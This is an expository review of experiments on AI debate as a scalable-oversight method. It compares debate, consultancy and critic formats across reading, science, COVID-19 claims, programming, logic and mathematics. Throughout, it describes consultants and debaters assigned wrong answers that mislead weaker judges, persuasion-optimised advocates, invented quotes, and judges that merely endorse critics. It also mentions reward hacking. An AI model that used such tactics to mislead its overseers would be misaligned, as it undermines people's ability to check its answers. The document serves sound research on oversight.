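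Better speech selection is probably not the only reason these debates succeeded where the earlier GPT-4 debates had failed. Before the main test, Khan and colleagues tried an older GPT-4 without best-of-N sampling, and debate still beat consultancy. The prompts may have mattered more, because Khan and colleagues used them to tell each debater to list possible quotes before writing and to attack the other side's case. GPT-4 had done both badly in the debates run by Michael and colleagues.

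Human judges who could question the debaters between rounds were exactly as accurate as those who only read a finished transcript. Accuracy fell when a model judge asked the questions.

### Stronger judges and more persuasive debaters

GPT-4-Turbo was the most accurate judge at every level of debater skill. Across the judge models, debate, which gives the judge two opposing cases, closed about 60% of the accuracy gap between answering with no help and answering with the whole story. It closed more of the gap for stronger judges, while consultancy, which gives the judge a single case that may be misleading, closed less.

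The weaker judges often responded to things other than the arguments. GPT-3.5-Turbo had the largest position bias, so swapping the two answers often changed its verdict. Even GPT-4-Turbo favored longer speeches, and its verdicts varied enough that taking the majority of three was 4 percentage points more accurate than using one. Pooling also helped human judges, who reached 95–98% accuracy when about six verdicts on a debate question were combined and weighted by confidence.

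In theory, debate helps judges of middling ability most, so its benefit should rise with judge ability and then fall. Experiments that hide the text can test only the rise. The stronger judges in these experiments did gain more from debate, but even a highly capable judge would still need the debaters because it cannot see the story.

To measure persuasiveness, Khan and colleagues held a tournament among 20 debaters, built from four models with different amounts of speech selection and revision. They gave each debater a chess-style Elo rating, on which a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the time. Debaters won more often when they argued for the correct answer, and this advantage grew with their overall rating. Judge accuracy therefore rose as the debaters became more persuasive, with all three judge models tested. Among consultants, however, selecting for persuasion helped the wrong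 ones more than the right ones, and judge accuracy fell.

The link between debater skill and judge accuracy partly held for human judges. They were less accurate with debaters built on Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo than with those built on GPT-4-Turbo. But they were about equally accurate with the two weaker debaters, although Claude 2.1's rating with model judges was 139 points above GPT-3.5-Turbo's and only 62 below GPT-4-Turbo's. A debater's rating with model judges therefore appears to be a rough guide to how accurately people will judge its debates. The link was also weaker when one model selected the speeches and another judged them.

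### Up to six rounds

Khan and colleagues also varied the number of rounds from one to six, using GPT-4-Turbo debaters and 400 questions. Model judges were most accurate after one or two rounds. With more rounds, the GPT-4-Turbo judge's accuracy stayed high, while the GPT-3.5-Turbo judge's fell significantly. Under consultancy, accuracy rose with more rounds. They used three rounds in their main experiments anyway, because a debater needs three to state a case, criticize the other side and reply to criticism.

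One suggested explanation is that weaker judges cannot reason well about a debate as it gets longer. This fits the results, since the debaters were the same for both judges and only the weaker judge got worse. But debates with more rounds also contained more text, up to 1,800 words after six rounds compared with 300 after one. GPT-3.5-Turbo may have struggled with the amount of text and not with the exchange of arguments. Dividing a fixed total of 900 words among one, three or six rounds would separate the effect of rounds from the effect of length.

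Another suggestion is that the debater with the wrong answer becomes more persuasive over time, but a different measurement in the same paper gives reason to doubt this for GPT-4-Turbo. When that model chose among the 16 versions of a speech, it estimated how likely the speaker's answer was to be right. Over successive rounds, these estimates fell for the wrong side and rose for the correct side. Accuracy need not rise as a result, because moving from 70% to 90% confidence in the right answer leaves the verdict unchanged. The evidence is also limited because the estimates used a stock reply in place of the opponent's real speech for that round. Wrong debaters might still have become more persuasive with GPT-3.5-Turbo, for which there is no such measurement.

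Khan and colleagues also blame poor quotes. In their analysis of human judges' mistakes, 67% of the wrong verdicts in debates involved poor quote selection by the debater arguing for the correct answer, who often missed a passage that would have settled the question. Some debaters repeated quotes from earlier rounds. This would explain why accuracy stopped rising, because a round without new evidence does little to help the judge. It does not explain why GPT-3.5-Turbo got worse, unless repetition confuses a weak judge.

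They attribute the rise in accuracy under consultancy to the judge becoming less inclined to agree with the consultant as it asks more questions. Both right and wrong consultants did become less persuasive over the rounds. But an equal loss of trust in both would not raise accuracy. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of right consultants' answers and 80% of wrong ones'. Since half the consultants are wrong, its accuracy is ½ × (90 + 20), or 55%. If both acceptance rates drop by 20 points, accuracy is ½ × (70 + 40), still 55%. Accuracy rises only if the judge loses more trust in wrong consultants than in right ones, so the extra rounds must have helped it tell them apart. The questions may have exposed gaps in the wrong consultants' evidence, or the added quotes alone may have done so.

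The experiment does not test the logarithmic growth in useful rounds that theory predicts, because this format did not make the debaters split the dispute into smaller parts. It also does not show how many rounds are best for people, since the human judges always had three. In a survey of 16 of these judges, 44% said more than three rounds would be useful, and none said they usually made up their mind after the first.

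### Training debaters through self-play

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) asked whether training debaters to win would also raise judge accuracy. Their debater was Llama3-8B, a much smaller model than GPT-4-Turbo. They trained it first on debates collected by Michael et al. and Khan et al., then by having it debate copies of itself. In the first of two rounds, the debaters gave opening speeches without seeing each other's, and in the second they replied.

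Arnesen and colleagues also trained the judge, because standard GPT-4-Turbo was overconfident and agreed with the consultant 72% of the time, although consultants were right only half the time. They fine-tuned it on human verdicts from the two earlier studies. They then measured its confidence by the probabilities it assigned to the two debaters' names, which were better calibrated than the percentages it wrote out.

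The debater's reward for a speech was the judge's confidence in its side at the end of the debate. The training method was a variant of direct preference optimization (DPO), which compares two outputs and makes the better one more likely. Standard DPO ignores how much better one output is. Arnesen and colleagues instead turned the rewards *r*₀ and *r*₁ of two speeches into a target probability of preferring the first:

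P(speech 0 preferred) = σ(γ*r*₀ − γ*r*₁),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability, and γ sets how strongly differences count. If γ were 10, rewards of 0.80 and 0.75 would give a target of 62%, and rewards of 0.80 and 0.30 would give 99%. The debater thus learns little from near-ties and a lot from clear wins.

Judge accuracy rose by 4 percentage points after debate training (p < 10⁻⁶). The training reward depended only on the judge's confidence, not on the correct answers to the questions about the stories. Training consultants to persuade the same judge produced no such rise.

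Arnesen and colleagues compared debate with the usual form of consultancy and two new ones. In ensembled consultancy, the judge hears a consultant for each answer separately, and its final confidence is the average of the two results. If the judge is 90% confident in answer A after one consultant and 80% confident in answer B (so 20% confident in A) after the other, its final confidence in A is the average of 90% and 20%, or 55%. In double consultancy, the judge reads both consultants' speeches together, but neither consultant sees the other's. This is close to a debate without rebuttals, and to what Radhakrishnan had tested.

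Double consultancy closed most of the accuracy gap between ordinary consultancy and debate. Rebuttal may not explain all of the remaining gap, because the consultants had trained to persuade a judge without an opponent, while the debaters had trained against one.

One sample question is whether a family in a story is traveling to settle new planets or to make money. The debater arguing for money quotes the grandfather's boast about a hundred-million-dollar fortune, while the other quotes another relative's plan to build up a community. A judge with a single consultant might see only one of these quotes, whereas double consultancy provides both before any rebuttal.

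### Better evidence or better checking

Debate may improve accuracy in these experiments mainly because the two opponents find the relevant passages for a judge who cannot look them up, rather than because their criticism helps the judge spot bad reasoning.

Khan and colleagues gave a GPT-4-Turbo judge only the debaters' quotes, only their arguments, or both. The judge was most accurate with the quotes alone and least accurate with the arguments alone. Adding arguments to the quotes lowered accuracy because it gave the debater with the wrong answer more ways to mislead. Parrish and colleagues had found the same pattern two years earlier with human judges and excerpts. In Khan and colleagues' study, 81% of the human judges surveyed also said they relied mostly on quotes. More persuasive debaters may have improved accuracy partly by providing better evidence, since they used more verified quotes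 and invented fewer.

Debate's advantage over consultancy cannot come only from showing judges more evidence. In Michael and colleagues' experiments with human debaters and consultants, judges saw an average of 3.5% of the story in debates and 5.8% in consultancies, yet were more accurate in debates. Michael and colleagues suggest that a claim becomes more credible when an opponent has had the chance to refute it and hasn't, so debaters need fewer quotes to support it. A judge may also do better with a few quotes from both sides than with many from one. In 52% of the human consultancies that judges got wrong, the judge had failed to get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant, evidence that an opponent would have had every reason to quote.

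A neutral search tool could help separate these possibilities. If a judge did as well with passages from such a tool as with a debate, the debaters' arguments would add nothing. The quotes-only test does not settle this, because the quotes were chosen by opposing debaters who were trying to win.

Hidden-text experiments give good evidence that opposing advocates can inform a judge about a document, at least when the judge can trust the quotes. Khan and colleagues caution that without verification a debater could invent a different story to fit its answer, and that a model may know things it cannot quote from any source.

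In their own experiments without a hidden text, GPT-4 served as both debater and judge on ten standard benchmarks, and debate was less accurate than the best single-model method on all but TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. Claude 2 also gained no accuracy from judging debates between GPT-4 debaters, although GPT-4 was the stronger model. They suggest that a judge who can see the problem may rely on its own knowledge and disregard the debate. They also suggest that debate failed because the debaters often conceded when they had to defend a wrong answer. Conceding makes for a poor debate, but it should have made the judge's task easier, so it does not explain the lack of a gain.

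These results are for models from 2023. Khan and colleagues thought the experiment with a weaker judge was worth repeating on the next generation of models. Later in 2024, Kenton and colleagues compared tasks where the text is hidden from the judge with tasks where the judge can see it. In 2026, Elasky and colleagues used programming problems and logic puzzles that the judge could read in full.

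## Experiments across subjects in which the judge sees the whole problem

On QuALITY, the judge needs the debaters because it cannot read the story. Kenton and colleagues tested whether debate still helps a judge that has all the information and lacks only ability. They ran nine tasks of 128 questions each, which took about five million model calls. The debaters and consultants were Gemini Pro 1.5. The judges were Gemma 7B (a small open model), GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro 1.0 and Gemini Pro 1.5. The results therefore describe debate between models from 2024 or earlier.

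| Task | What the question asks | What only the debaters see |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Reading comprehension on long stories | The story |
| BoolQ | Yes-or-no questions on Wikipedia articles | The article |
| GPQA with explanation | Very difficult science questions | An expert's explanation of the answer |
| GPQA | Questions from the same set | Nothing |
| MMLU | School and college questions on many subjects | Nothing |
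| GSM8K | Which of two short programs solves a school mathematics problem | Nothing |
| PrOntoQA | Which of two chains of logical reasoning is correct | Nothing |
| TruthfulQA | Questions that invite common misconceptions | Nothing |
| MMMU | College questions with an image | Nothing |

In the main experiment, debaters with assigned sides wrote simultaneously for three rounds, with at most 150 words per speech. Gemini Pro 1.5 picked the most persuasive of four drafts for each speech.

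### Results for each judge

Debate beat consultancy on hidden-text, text-only and image tasks, but the evidence is weakest for images because there was only one image task and only Gemini Pro 1.5 could judge it. Kenton and colleagues call the difference on images significant in their main text, but in their appendix they report low p-values for every task type except images.

The comparison with direct answering depends much more on the judge and the task.

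| Judge | Hidden text (3 tasks) | Text only (5 tasks) | Images (1 task) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | Debate no better | Debate worse | – |
| GPT-3.5 | Debate better | Debate better (p = 0.037) | – |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Debate better | No significant difference (p = 0.1) | – |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | Debate better | Debate worse | No significant difference (p = 0.11) |

The first column extends the main result of *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* to two more tasks and a different set of models. But all four judges, even the weakest, did better when they read the hidden article themselves than when they read a debate about it.

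The arguments may matter little once the judge has a quote, as in one BoolQ debate over whether the cystic duct is the same as the common bile duct. Both debaters quoted the same sentence about how the common bile duct forms where the cystic duct joins another duct. One concluded that the cystic duct is part of the common bile duct and therefore the same thing, and the other that two ducts which join must be different. A judge who reads the quoted sentence can settle the question without either argument.

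On the text-only tasks, debate significantly beat direct answering for only one of the four judges, GPT-3.5. Its p-value of 0.037 is above the 0.0125 threshold that the usual correction for testing four judges would set. Gemini Pro 1.0 had a p-value of 0.1 but was about as good at judging as GPT-3.5, so the difference in p-values is no reason to think that debate helps one and not the other. Kenton and colleagues regard these two judges as the most informative, because Gemma 7B was probably too weak to learn much from a debate and Gemini Pro 1.5 was no weaker than the debaters. They conclude that debate had a small benefit or none.

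The experiment is less informative about individual subjects. At 75% accuracy, a sample of 128 questions has a margin of error of about ±7.5 percentage points. Debate could therefore help noticeably more with logic than with general knowledge, for example, and a comparison of single tasks might miss the difference.

### Why a capable judge gains little

A debate can correct a judge that would have been wrong, and it can mislead a judge that would have been right. Suppose the judge alone is right with probability *p*. If debate corrects a share *c* of its wrong answers and spoils a share *s* of its right ones, then:

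Change in accuracy = (1 − *p*) × *c* − *p* × *s*

If a debate corrects 40% of a judge's wrong answers and spoils 15% of its right ones, a judge that can only guess (*p* = 50%) gains 12.5 percentage points. A judge that is right 80% of the time loses 4, because it has few wrong answers to correct and many right ones to spoil. Hiding the text lowers *p* toward 50% and showing the whole problem raises it, so the same quality of debate can help in the first setting and do harm in the second.

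A better judge should also be harder to mislead, which would lower *s* and might preserve the gain. Gemini Pro 1.5 was evidently still misled too often for that. Assigning sides makes the judge easier to mislead, because on a question it finds easy, half of what it reads argues for the wrong answer and comes from a debater as capable as itself.

Kenton and colleagues looked at 24 debates that Gemini Pro 1.5 judged wrongly, 12 from PrOntoQA and 12 from TruthfulQA. In 11 of the 12 PrOntoQA debates, the judge made a logical error of its own. The losing debater had often pointed to the exact flaw in the other side's reasoning, but the judge did not act on it.

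The TruthfulQA errors were more varied. Six of the questions were ambiguous, and the debater with the wrong answer won by choosing a reading that suited it. Two errors came from poor arguments by the honest debater, two from a judge that overlooked part of the question, and one from faulty logic. The last question required an outside fact that the judge could not verify.

Judges also seem to make too little use of what the debaters write. Asking judges to reason in writing before the verdict did not help, and it sometimes lowered accuracy. Kenton and colleagues suspect that weaker judges then rely on their own reasoning and disregard better reasoning in the speeches. Debater strength also mattered less on text-only tasks. In a tournament of one-round debates among five debaters, a higher Elo rating went with higher judge accuracy when the text was hidden. When the text was not hidden, both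 the ratings and the judge's accuracy varied less from debater to debater.

### One round or three

Cutting debates and consultancies from three rounds to one had no significant effect on judge accuracy. A one-round debate has only opening speeches, so the criticism and replies in the later rounds had no measurable benefit, even in mathematics and logic, where criticism ought to be most useful.

Kenton and colleagues call this a mildly negative sign for debate, but think training might teach debaters to use the later rounds better. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) provides some support for this, since an extra rebuttal during training helped more when the judge was weaker. Kenton and colleagues' prompts also did not ask debaters to narrow the dispute, so a debater could reply to every objection in round three and leave the judge with just as much to check as before.

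Most other changes to the format made little difference either:

- Replacing the best of four drafts with a single draft did not substantially lower accuracy, although selection seemed to raise a debater's Elo rating.
- Six worked examples in the judge's prompt did not produce a significant improvement, and on some tasks the longer prompt left Gemma 7B unable to give a valid answer.
- Letting one debater read the other's speech before replying had no significant effect, so the last word seems to have been worth little.
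- Judges favored an answer because of its position more in debates than in the other formats, but judging each question in both orders did not change their average accuracy.

The most discouraging of these results is that best-of-N draft selection made debaters more persuasive without making judges more accurate. Researchers use best-of-N as a low-compute stand-in for training.

### When the model chooses its answer

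A company that trains a model with debate would probably let it give its own answer. Kenton and colleagues approximated this with open consultancy and open debate, using only the existing transcripts in which the assigned answer matched the one Gemini Pro 1.5 gave when asked directly. Gemini's direct answers were right on 88% of the hidden-text questions, 84% of the text-only questions and 71% of the image questions.

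Judges in open consultancy mostly agreed with the consultant, and were about as easily convinced when it was wrong as when it was right. In open debate they were much better at rejecting wrong answers, but they also rejected more right ones. Overall, open consultancy gave higher accuracy on hidden-text tasks. On the other tasks, the two formats were about equally accurate for Gemini Pro 1.5, and open consultancy was more accurate for the weaker judges.

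Overall accuracy is higher with consultancy because the model is usually right. On text-only tasks, the model gave 84 right answers for every 16 wrong ones, so each percentage point of accuracy lost on the right answers cancels a gain of 5.25 points on the wrong ones. The ratio is more than 7 to 1 on the hidden-text tasks and about 2.4 to 1 on the image task. An opponent is therefore least likely to raise overall accuracy where the model makes the fewest mistakes.

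Training, however, depends on whether the judge can tell right answers from wrong ones. Open debate gives a more informative training signal even when the judge's verdicts are no more accurate.

One weakness of this analysis is that the debaters didn't choose which answer to defend. They were assigned answers that happened to match the ones they would have given, and they might argue differently for answers they had chosen themselves. The setup also puts debate at a disadvantage, because the opponent must attack the model's answer even when the opponent agrees with that answer. Kenton suggested dropping this rule, and Elasky and colleagues did so in 2026.

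### Judges trained to judge debates

Kenton and colleagues argue that their results may understate how well debate can work. Developers fine-tune models largely on questions and answers, and choose fine-tuning methods by how well the models answer benchmark questions. This prepares the judges to answer questions directly, but not to weigh two opposing cases. Adding a few examples to the prompt did not fix this, but training the judges on debates might.

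*GPT-3.5 judges can supervise GPT-4o debaters in capability asymmetric debates* tested debate on MMLU-Pro, a set of questions in mathematics, chemistry, law, history and other subjects. Each question has ten options, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet picked the most plausible wrong one to set against the right one. The experimenters fine-tuned each judge on 500 debates with known answers, and a "blind" judge on the same 500 questions without the debates. They then tested both kinds of judge on 1,000 other questions.

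| Fine-tuned judge | No debate | Debaters of the judge's own model | GPT-4o debaters | GPT-4o debaters, best of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 69.2% | 69.8% | 73.2% | 75.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 73.0% | 77.7% | 79.3% | 79.8% |
| GPT-4o | 79.8% | 82.9% (not significant) | – | – |

The two weaker judges gained between 4 and 7 percentage points from GPT-4o's debates, although they could see everything the debaters saw. With these debates, GPT-4o mini was about as accurate as a GPT-4o judge without a debate. Fine-tuning the judge seems to have been necessary. An untrained GPT-3.5 judge never reached the accuracy of the blind judge, whichever models debated, though the blind judge had been trained.

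It is less clear that the judges gained by weighing the arguments. The blind judge answered straight from the question, while the other judge first read pages of worked reasoning. GPT-4o mini gained 4.7 points from debates between copies of itself, about three quarters of what it gained from GPT-4o's debates. Much of its improvement may therefore come from reading any reasoning at all, and a blind judge that wrote out its own reasoning first would have been a fairer baseline. The GPT-3.5 results are better evidence for debate, because that judge gained almost nothing from its own debates but 4 points from the stronger model's.

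The gain disappeared when the experimenters trained judges on debates by a mixture of weaker and stronger models. They suspect that these judges learned to ignore the debates. GPQA was too small for fine-tuning, so the experiments don't show whether the result extends to harder science.

### Mathematics and contracts

A smaller replication of the text-only results used only GSM8K. The replicators generated 100 wrong answers with worked solutions and paired them with correct ones. Seven models, from Llama 2 7B to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, debated for one round before four judges. Debate was slightly better than consultancy but did not consistently beat direct answering. More persuasive debaters did not make the judges more accurate.

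The last finding is weaker evidence about debate than it seems, because the ratings did not measure mathematical ability. GPT-4o, one of the strongest models in the tournament, ranked last with both Llama judges, sixth with GPT-3.5 as judge and fifth with itself as judge. GPT-3.5 ranked first with both GPT judges. This may partly reflect a preference for related models, since GPT-3.5 sided most often with itself and Llama 2 7B with the larger Llama model. Kenton and colleagues suspected a similar bias in their Gemini judges, which rated GPT-3.5 lower than its abilities would suggest. If a judge rewards familiar style, selecting or training debaters to win its approval will produce more of that style, and there is no reason to expect accuracy to improve as a result.

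In law, Johnson, Bilgin and Licato (2026), in *The Judge Effect in Two-Round Legal Debate on LegalBench*, instead varied whether the debate had a judge. Two advocate models debated a contract question for two rounds, with or without a judge model. Adding the judge raised accuracy in all three setups. This is encouraging because each setup used one model for every role, so the judge was no more capable than the advocates. But the comparison doesn't show whether debate makes a judge more accurate. A model that reads the contract and answers directly might do as well with fewer tokens. Johnson and colleagues report token use alongside accuracy, which matters because a judge has to read everything the advocates wrote.

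### Contested claims

Judges in all these experiments had little reason to care which answer was right. But *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested debate on a subject about which people already had strong opinions. It used 121 claims about COVID-19 that experts had checked against journal articles, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical ones. The judges were 68 Americans. Half accepted the scientific consensus on COVID-19, and half believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks don't work.

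Each judge first rated a claim true or false, then went through three rounds with either two GPT-4o debaters or one GPT-4o consultant, and then rated the claim again. The judges could ask questions but could not see the sources, so this is a hidden-information task. Unlike in QuALITY, the sources could be wrong, because Rahman and colleagues gave the models both reliable pages and misinformation to cite. A debater could therefore quote a real page in support of a false claim.

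| Judges | Debate, before → after | Consultancy, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream beliefs | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Skeptical beliefs | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Mainstream and skeptical judges were both about 7 percentage points more accurate after a debate than before it. The difference between the two formats was large for mainstream judges but not statistically significant for skeptical judges.

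The formula for corrected and spoiled answers helps explain the result. Among mainstream judges, debate corrected 43% of wrong first answers and consultancy corrected 42%, but debate spoiled only 13% of right answers, while consultancy spoiled 36%. The second debater therefore mostly helped judges who were already right keep their answers. When a lone consultant argued for a wrong answer to a judge who had started with the right one, the judge switched about half the time.

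At those rates, debate would stop helping a judge who was right more than 76% of the time without it. The rates would probably change for a more knowledgeable judge, but 76% gives a rough idea of how little accuracy a judge needs before debate stops helping.

Debate also improved the judges' sense of how much they knew. The Brier score is the average squared gap between a person's confidence and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), so lower is better. The judges' score improved from 0.272 to 0.231 with debate and worsened from 0.266 to 0.335 with consultancy, which is worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by always giving 50% confidence.

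The comparison between formats is not entirely fair, because the debate judges were more practiced and perhaps more careful. All 68 people judged consultancies first, and Rahman and colleagues then selected 51 of them for the debates, partly for how thoughtfully they had engaged and how well they explained their reasoning. Their accuracy before the debates was only slightly higher, which suggests that they did not know much more about COVID-19, but they may have been better at weighing arguments. The 7-point gain is unaffected by this selection because it compares the debate judges with their own first answers.

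Model judges also did better with debate than with consultancy. Accuracy after a debate was 69.8% for GPT-4o and 70.7% for the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B, both close to human judges' accuracy. When GPT-4o judged in the role of one of the human participants, with that person's background and beliefs in its prompt, its accuracy rose to between 77% and 79%. The reason for this improvement is unclear, since about half of those people held beliefs that conflicted with the science.

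Rahman and colleagues repeated the test with 184 claims about climate change and only model judges. Accuracy again varied less with debate than with consultancy, which raised accuracy when the consultant was right and sharply lowered it when the consultant was wrong. But Qwen2.5-7B only sometimes did better with a debate than without help. The judge models had probably been trained on a good deal of text about climate change, so they had less to learn from the debaters than the hidden sources would suggest.

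### Which feature of a domain matters

Subject explains little about when debate helps. Debate beat direct answering on fiction, encyclopedia articles, graduate-level science and COVID-19 when the judge could not see the source. It had little or no benefit on a mixture of mathematics, logic, general knowledge and science questions that had no source to hide. GPQA questions appear in both groups, so subject alone is unlikely to explain the difference. The samples are too small to rule out differences between subjects within each group.

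Hidden information is the better predictor, but the hidden-text tasks had a second advantage. Software checked the debaters' quotes, so the judge could trust the new facts it received. In the GPQA version, those facts came from an expert's explanation of the right answer, which the honest debater only had to quote. Debaters on text-only tasks had nothing comparable. In one TruthfulQA consultancy, the consultant claimed that a program first beat a professional at Go in 1996, and there was no software to flag the claim as unsupported. When the judge asked for the names of the program and the player, the consultant began its reply with the long history of AI in Go.

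Whether the judge can check an answer seems to matter more than whether the answer is checkable in principle. A few lines of code could settle any PrOntoQA question, yet Gemini Pro 1.5 made logical errors even after a debater had shown it where to look. Debate still helped with the COVID-19 claims, which were much harder to verify.

These data suggest that debate helps when it gives the judge something it lacks and can use. Hiding a text from the judge is the simplest way to set this up, but results from fine-tuned judges on MMLU-Pro suggest that it is not the only way. Elasky and colleagues, using 2026 models, found gains for five of eight pairings of debater and judge on code, logic and mathematics problems that the judge could read in full. The format also matters on such problems. When Elasky and Nakasako had two models propose solutions to coding and reasoning problems, debate lowered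 the accuracy of the verdict in six of eight comparisons.

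## Experiments on the gap between critic and judge

When the judge can read the whole problem, debate helps some judges and not others. To find out which, Elasky and colleagues kept the debate format fixed and varied the models, always pairing a stronger debater with a weaker judge. Their May 2026 preprint covers programming and logic, and a post on the same project, which they rewrote in June 2026, adds competition mathematics.

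### Which pairings gained

In these proposer-critic debates, the critic is another instance of the proposer's model. The critic declares whether it agrees with the proposer's solution before the speeches begin, and neither side may change its position afterwards. The prompts describe a collaborative review in which both can win, so the critic has no incentive to attack a solution it evaluates as correct.

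The main baseline is open consultancy, which has no critic. Two shorter formats leave out the speeches. In one, the judge sees only the solution, and in the other it also sees the critic's first critique.

The problems came from three subjects:

- Programming: 976 contest problems from CodeContests+, a dataset that checks programs with hidden tests.
- Logic: the 120 evaluation puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids, and the solver has to work out the rule and produce a new grid exactly.
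- Mathematics: between 721 and 745 problems per pairing, from three sets of competition problems.

The table gives debate's gain over open consultancy in percentage points. The numbers in the Qwen and gpt-oss model names are parameter counts in billions.

| Subject | Debater (solves alone) | Judge (solves alone) | Macro-F1 gain | Accuracy gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro (62.5%) | Gemini 3 Flash (12.5%) | +14.0 | +10.8 |
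| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 (60.5%) | Claude Opus 4.5 (28.8%) | +15.8 | +10.9 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B (73.7%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | +14.1 | +7.6 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B (67.7%) | gpt-oss-20B (59.0%) | +1.4 | +1.3 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | Qwen3-4B (52.0%) | −0.2 | +0.6 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +15.5 | +2.5 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +6.4 | +5.0 |
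| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | +3.4 | +1.5 |

The solve rates come from the May preprint, which has none for mathematics. The macro-F1 gains follow from the scores in the June post, and the accuracy gains come from Elasky and colleagues' reply to it. For programming and logic, the May and June gains in macro-F1 agree to within about 0.1 point. Five of the eight pairings improved on both measures. The accuracy changes in the other three were small enough to be due to chance.

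Most of the improvement in logic and programming came from catching wrong solutions. With consultancy, Gemini 3 Flash approved a wrong solution in 18.3% of its verdicts, compared with 8.3% after a debate. The share fell from 27.7% to 18.5% for Opus 4.5 and from 16.0% to 8.7% for Qwen3.5-35B in programming. Wrong rejections hardly changed, so these judges had not simply become less willing to approve solutions.

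In one ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, the proposer's grid had 165 wrong cells. The proposer claimed that each quarter of the answer was either a copy or a mirror image of the input. In the consultancy, the judge accepted this claim and checked only cells that the proposer had listed, although one of the worked examples contradicted it. In the debate, the critic objected that the input appeared twice. The critic later dropped this objection, but the judge checked it against all five worked examples and rejected the grid.

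The gains do not seem to come from extra text or computation. In programming, Elasky and colleagues gave the judge a second consultant, which wrote and defended a separate solution. Macro-F1 did not change significantly for Qwen3.5-35B and fell by 5.6 points for Qwen3-4B.

The table overstates the benefit of debate in mathematics, because consultancy made the judges worse there. All three did better when they saw only the solution than when they also read the proposer's defense. Compared with judging from the solution alone, debate raised macro-F1 by 4.9 points for Qwen3.5-35B, made almost no difference for gpt-oss-20B and lowered it by 5.0 points for Qwen3-4B. The 6.4-point gain over consultancy for gpt-oss-20B is therefore best read as debate avoiding the harm that one-sided advocacy did. In logic, and for Qwen3.5-35B in programming, debate beat judging from the solution alone by 15 to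 19 points.

### Why solve rates do not predict the gain

The debater's lead over its judge in solving problems is a poor predictor of the gain from debate. In programming, Qwen3.5-122B solved 8.5 points more than its judge and gpt-oss-120B solved 8.7 points more than its own, yet debate added 14 points of macro-F1 with Qwen3.5-122B and about 1 with gpt-oss-120B. The judge's solve rate is no better a predictor, since Gemini 3 Flash solved one puzzle in eight and gained far more than gpt-oss-20B, which solved most of its problems.

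Elasky and colleagues also measured how much better each debater was at checking solutions than at producing them. Every debater was better at checking, including the two whose judges gained nothing. The gain instead tracked the difference between the critic's and the judge's ability to decide whether a given solution is correct. The next table shows this with accuracies calculated from the error counts in the May preprint.

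| Subject | Judge | Critic's accuracy | Judge's accuracy, solution alone | Judge's accuracy, full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3 Flash | 91% | 76% | 92% |
| Logic | Opus 4.5 | 78% | 63% | 81% |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | 89% | 78% | 88% |
| Programming | gpt-oss-20B | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Programming | Qwen3-4B | 76% | 75% | 78% |

The critics in the first three rows were 11 to 15 points more accurate than their judges. In the last two rows, the critic was about as good as the judge or slightly worse, so the judge had little to learn from it. The Opus 4.5 results also show why solving and judging differ. When Opus 4.5 saw only the solution, it often rejected correct grids for puzzles that it could not solve itself. The critic's first critique raised its approval of correct solutions by 33 points.

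In the three pairings that gained accuracy, the judge was about as accurate as the critic by the end. A developer who trusted the critic could therefore use its verdict and leave out the judge. The judge is useful only if the critic might be dishonest, and these experiments gave the critics no incentive to deceive.

### Checking a critique or summarizing it

Elasky and colleagues propose two conditions. The first is a better critic, and the second is a judge that treats a critique as a claim to check. To measure the second, they had Claude Opus review samples of verdicts and record whether the judge had done any work of its own, such as tracing the program or building a counterexample.

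Among correct verdicts, the three judges that gained did such work 91–100% of the time in formats with a critic. The other two judges did it less often with a critic than without one. The rate fell from 67–82% to 16–31% for gpt-oss-20B and from 61–67% to 25–53% for Qwen3-4B.

In one gpt-oss debate, the program printed 4 for an input of 0, when the correct output was 1. The critic identified that input and the correct output but misstated what the program printed. The judge then drew up a table of test cases in which the program printed 1 for that input because of a special case that was not in the code. The judge dismissed the critic's objection and approved the solution with 99% confidence.

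The evidence for this second condition is weaker than for the first. No person checked Claude Opus's labels. Neither condition was met in the two pairings without a gain, so the data cannot show whether a judge that checks would gain from a mediocre critic, or whether a careless judge would gain from an excellent one. The gpt-oss pair gained over consultancy in mathematics but not in programming, so a model that fails in one subject may not fail in another.

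The two versions of the work also describe the judges differently. In May, Elasky and colleagues contrasted judges that verify with judges that summarize. In June, they wrote that much of debate's success probably comes from the critic's ability, with the judge merely endorsing the critic's view despite instructions to check. Both descriptions may be accurate. A judge can trace a program line by line but only in the places the critic pointed to, and the May review measured how often judges did some work, not whether that work could have overturned the critic's view.

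### How often the critic must be right

The June post reports how well each judge did when its critic was right and when it was wrong. The figures are recall, which normally means the share of one class of solutions that the judge labels correctly. As a simplification, they can be read as the chance of a right verdict. For Qwen3.5-35B judging Qwen3.5-122B, the chance is then 0.875 when the critic is right and 0.466 when it is wrong. If the critic is right with probability *c*:

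Judge accuracy = 0.875 × *c* + 0.466 × (1 − *c*)

Suppose that the judge would score 0.70 without a critic. Debate breaks even when the two are equal:

*c* = (0.70 − 0.466) / (0.875 − 0.466) = 0.234 / 0.409 ≈ 0.57

The critic would have to be right at least 57% of the time for debate to help. This threshold is higher when the judge is more accurate alone. In programming, Qwen3.5-35B was right about 78% of the time when it saw only the solution, so the threshold was also about 78%. Its critic exceeded this, at 89%.

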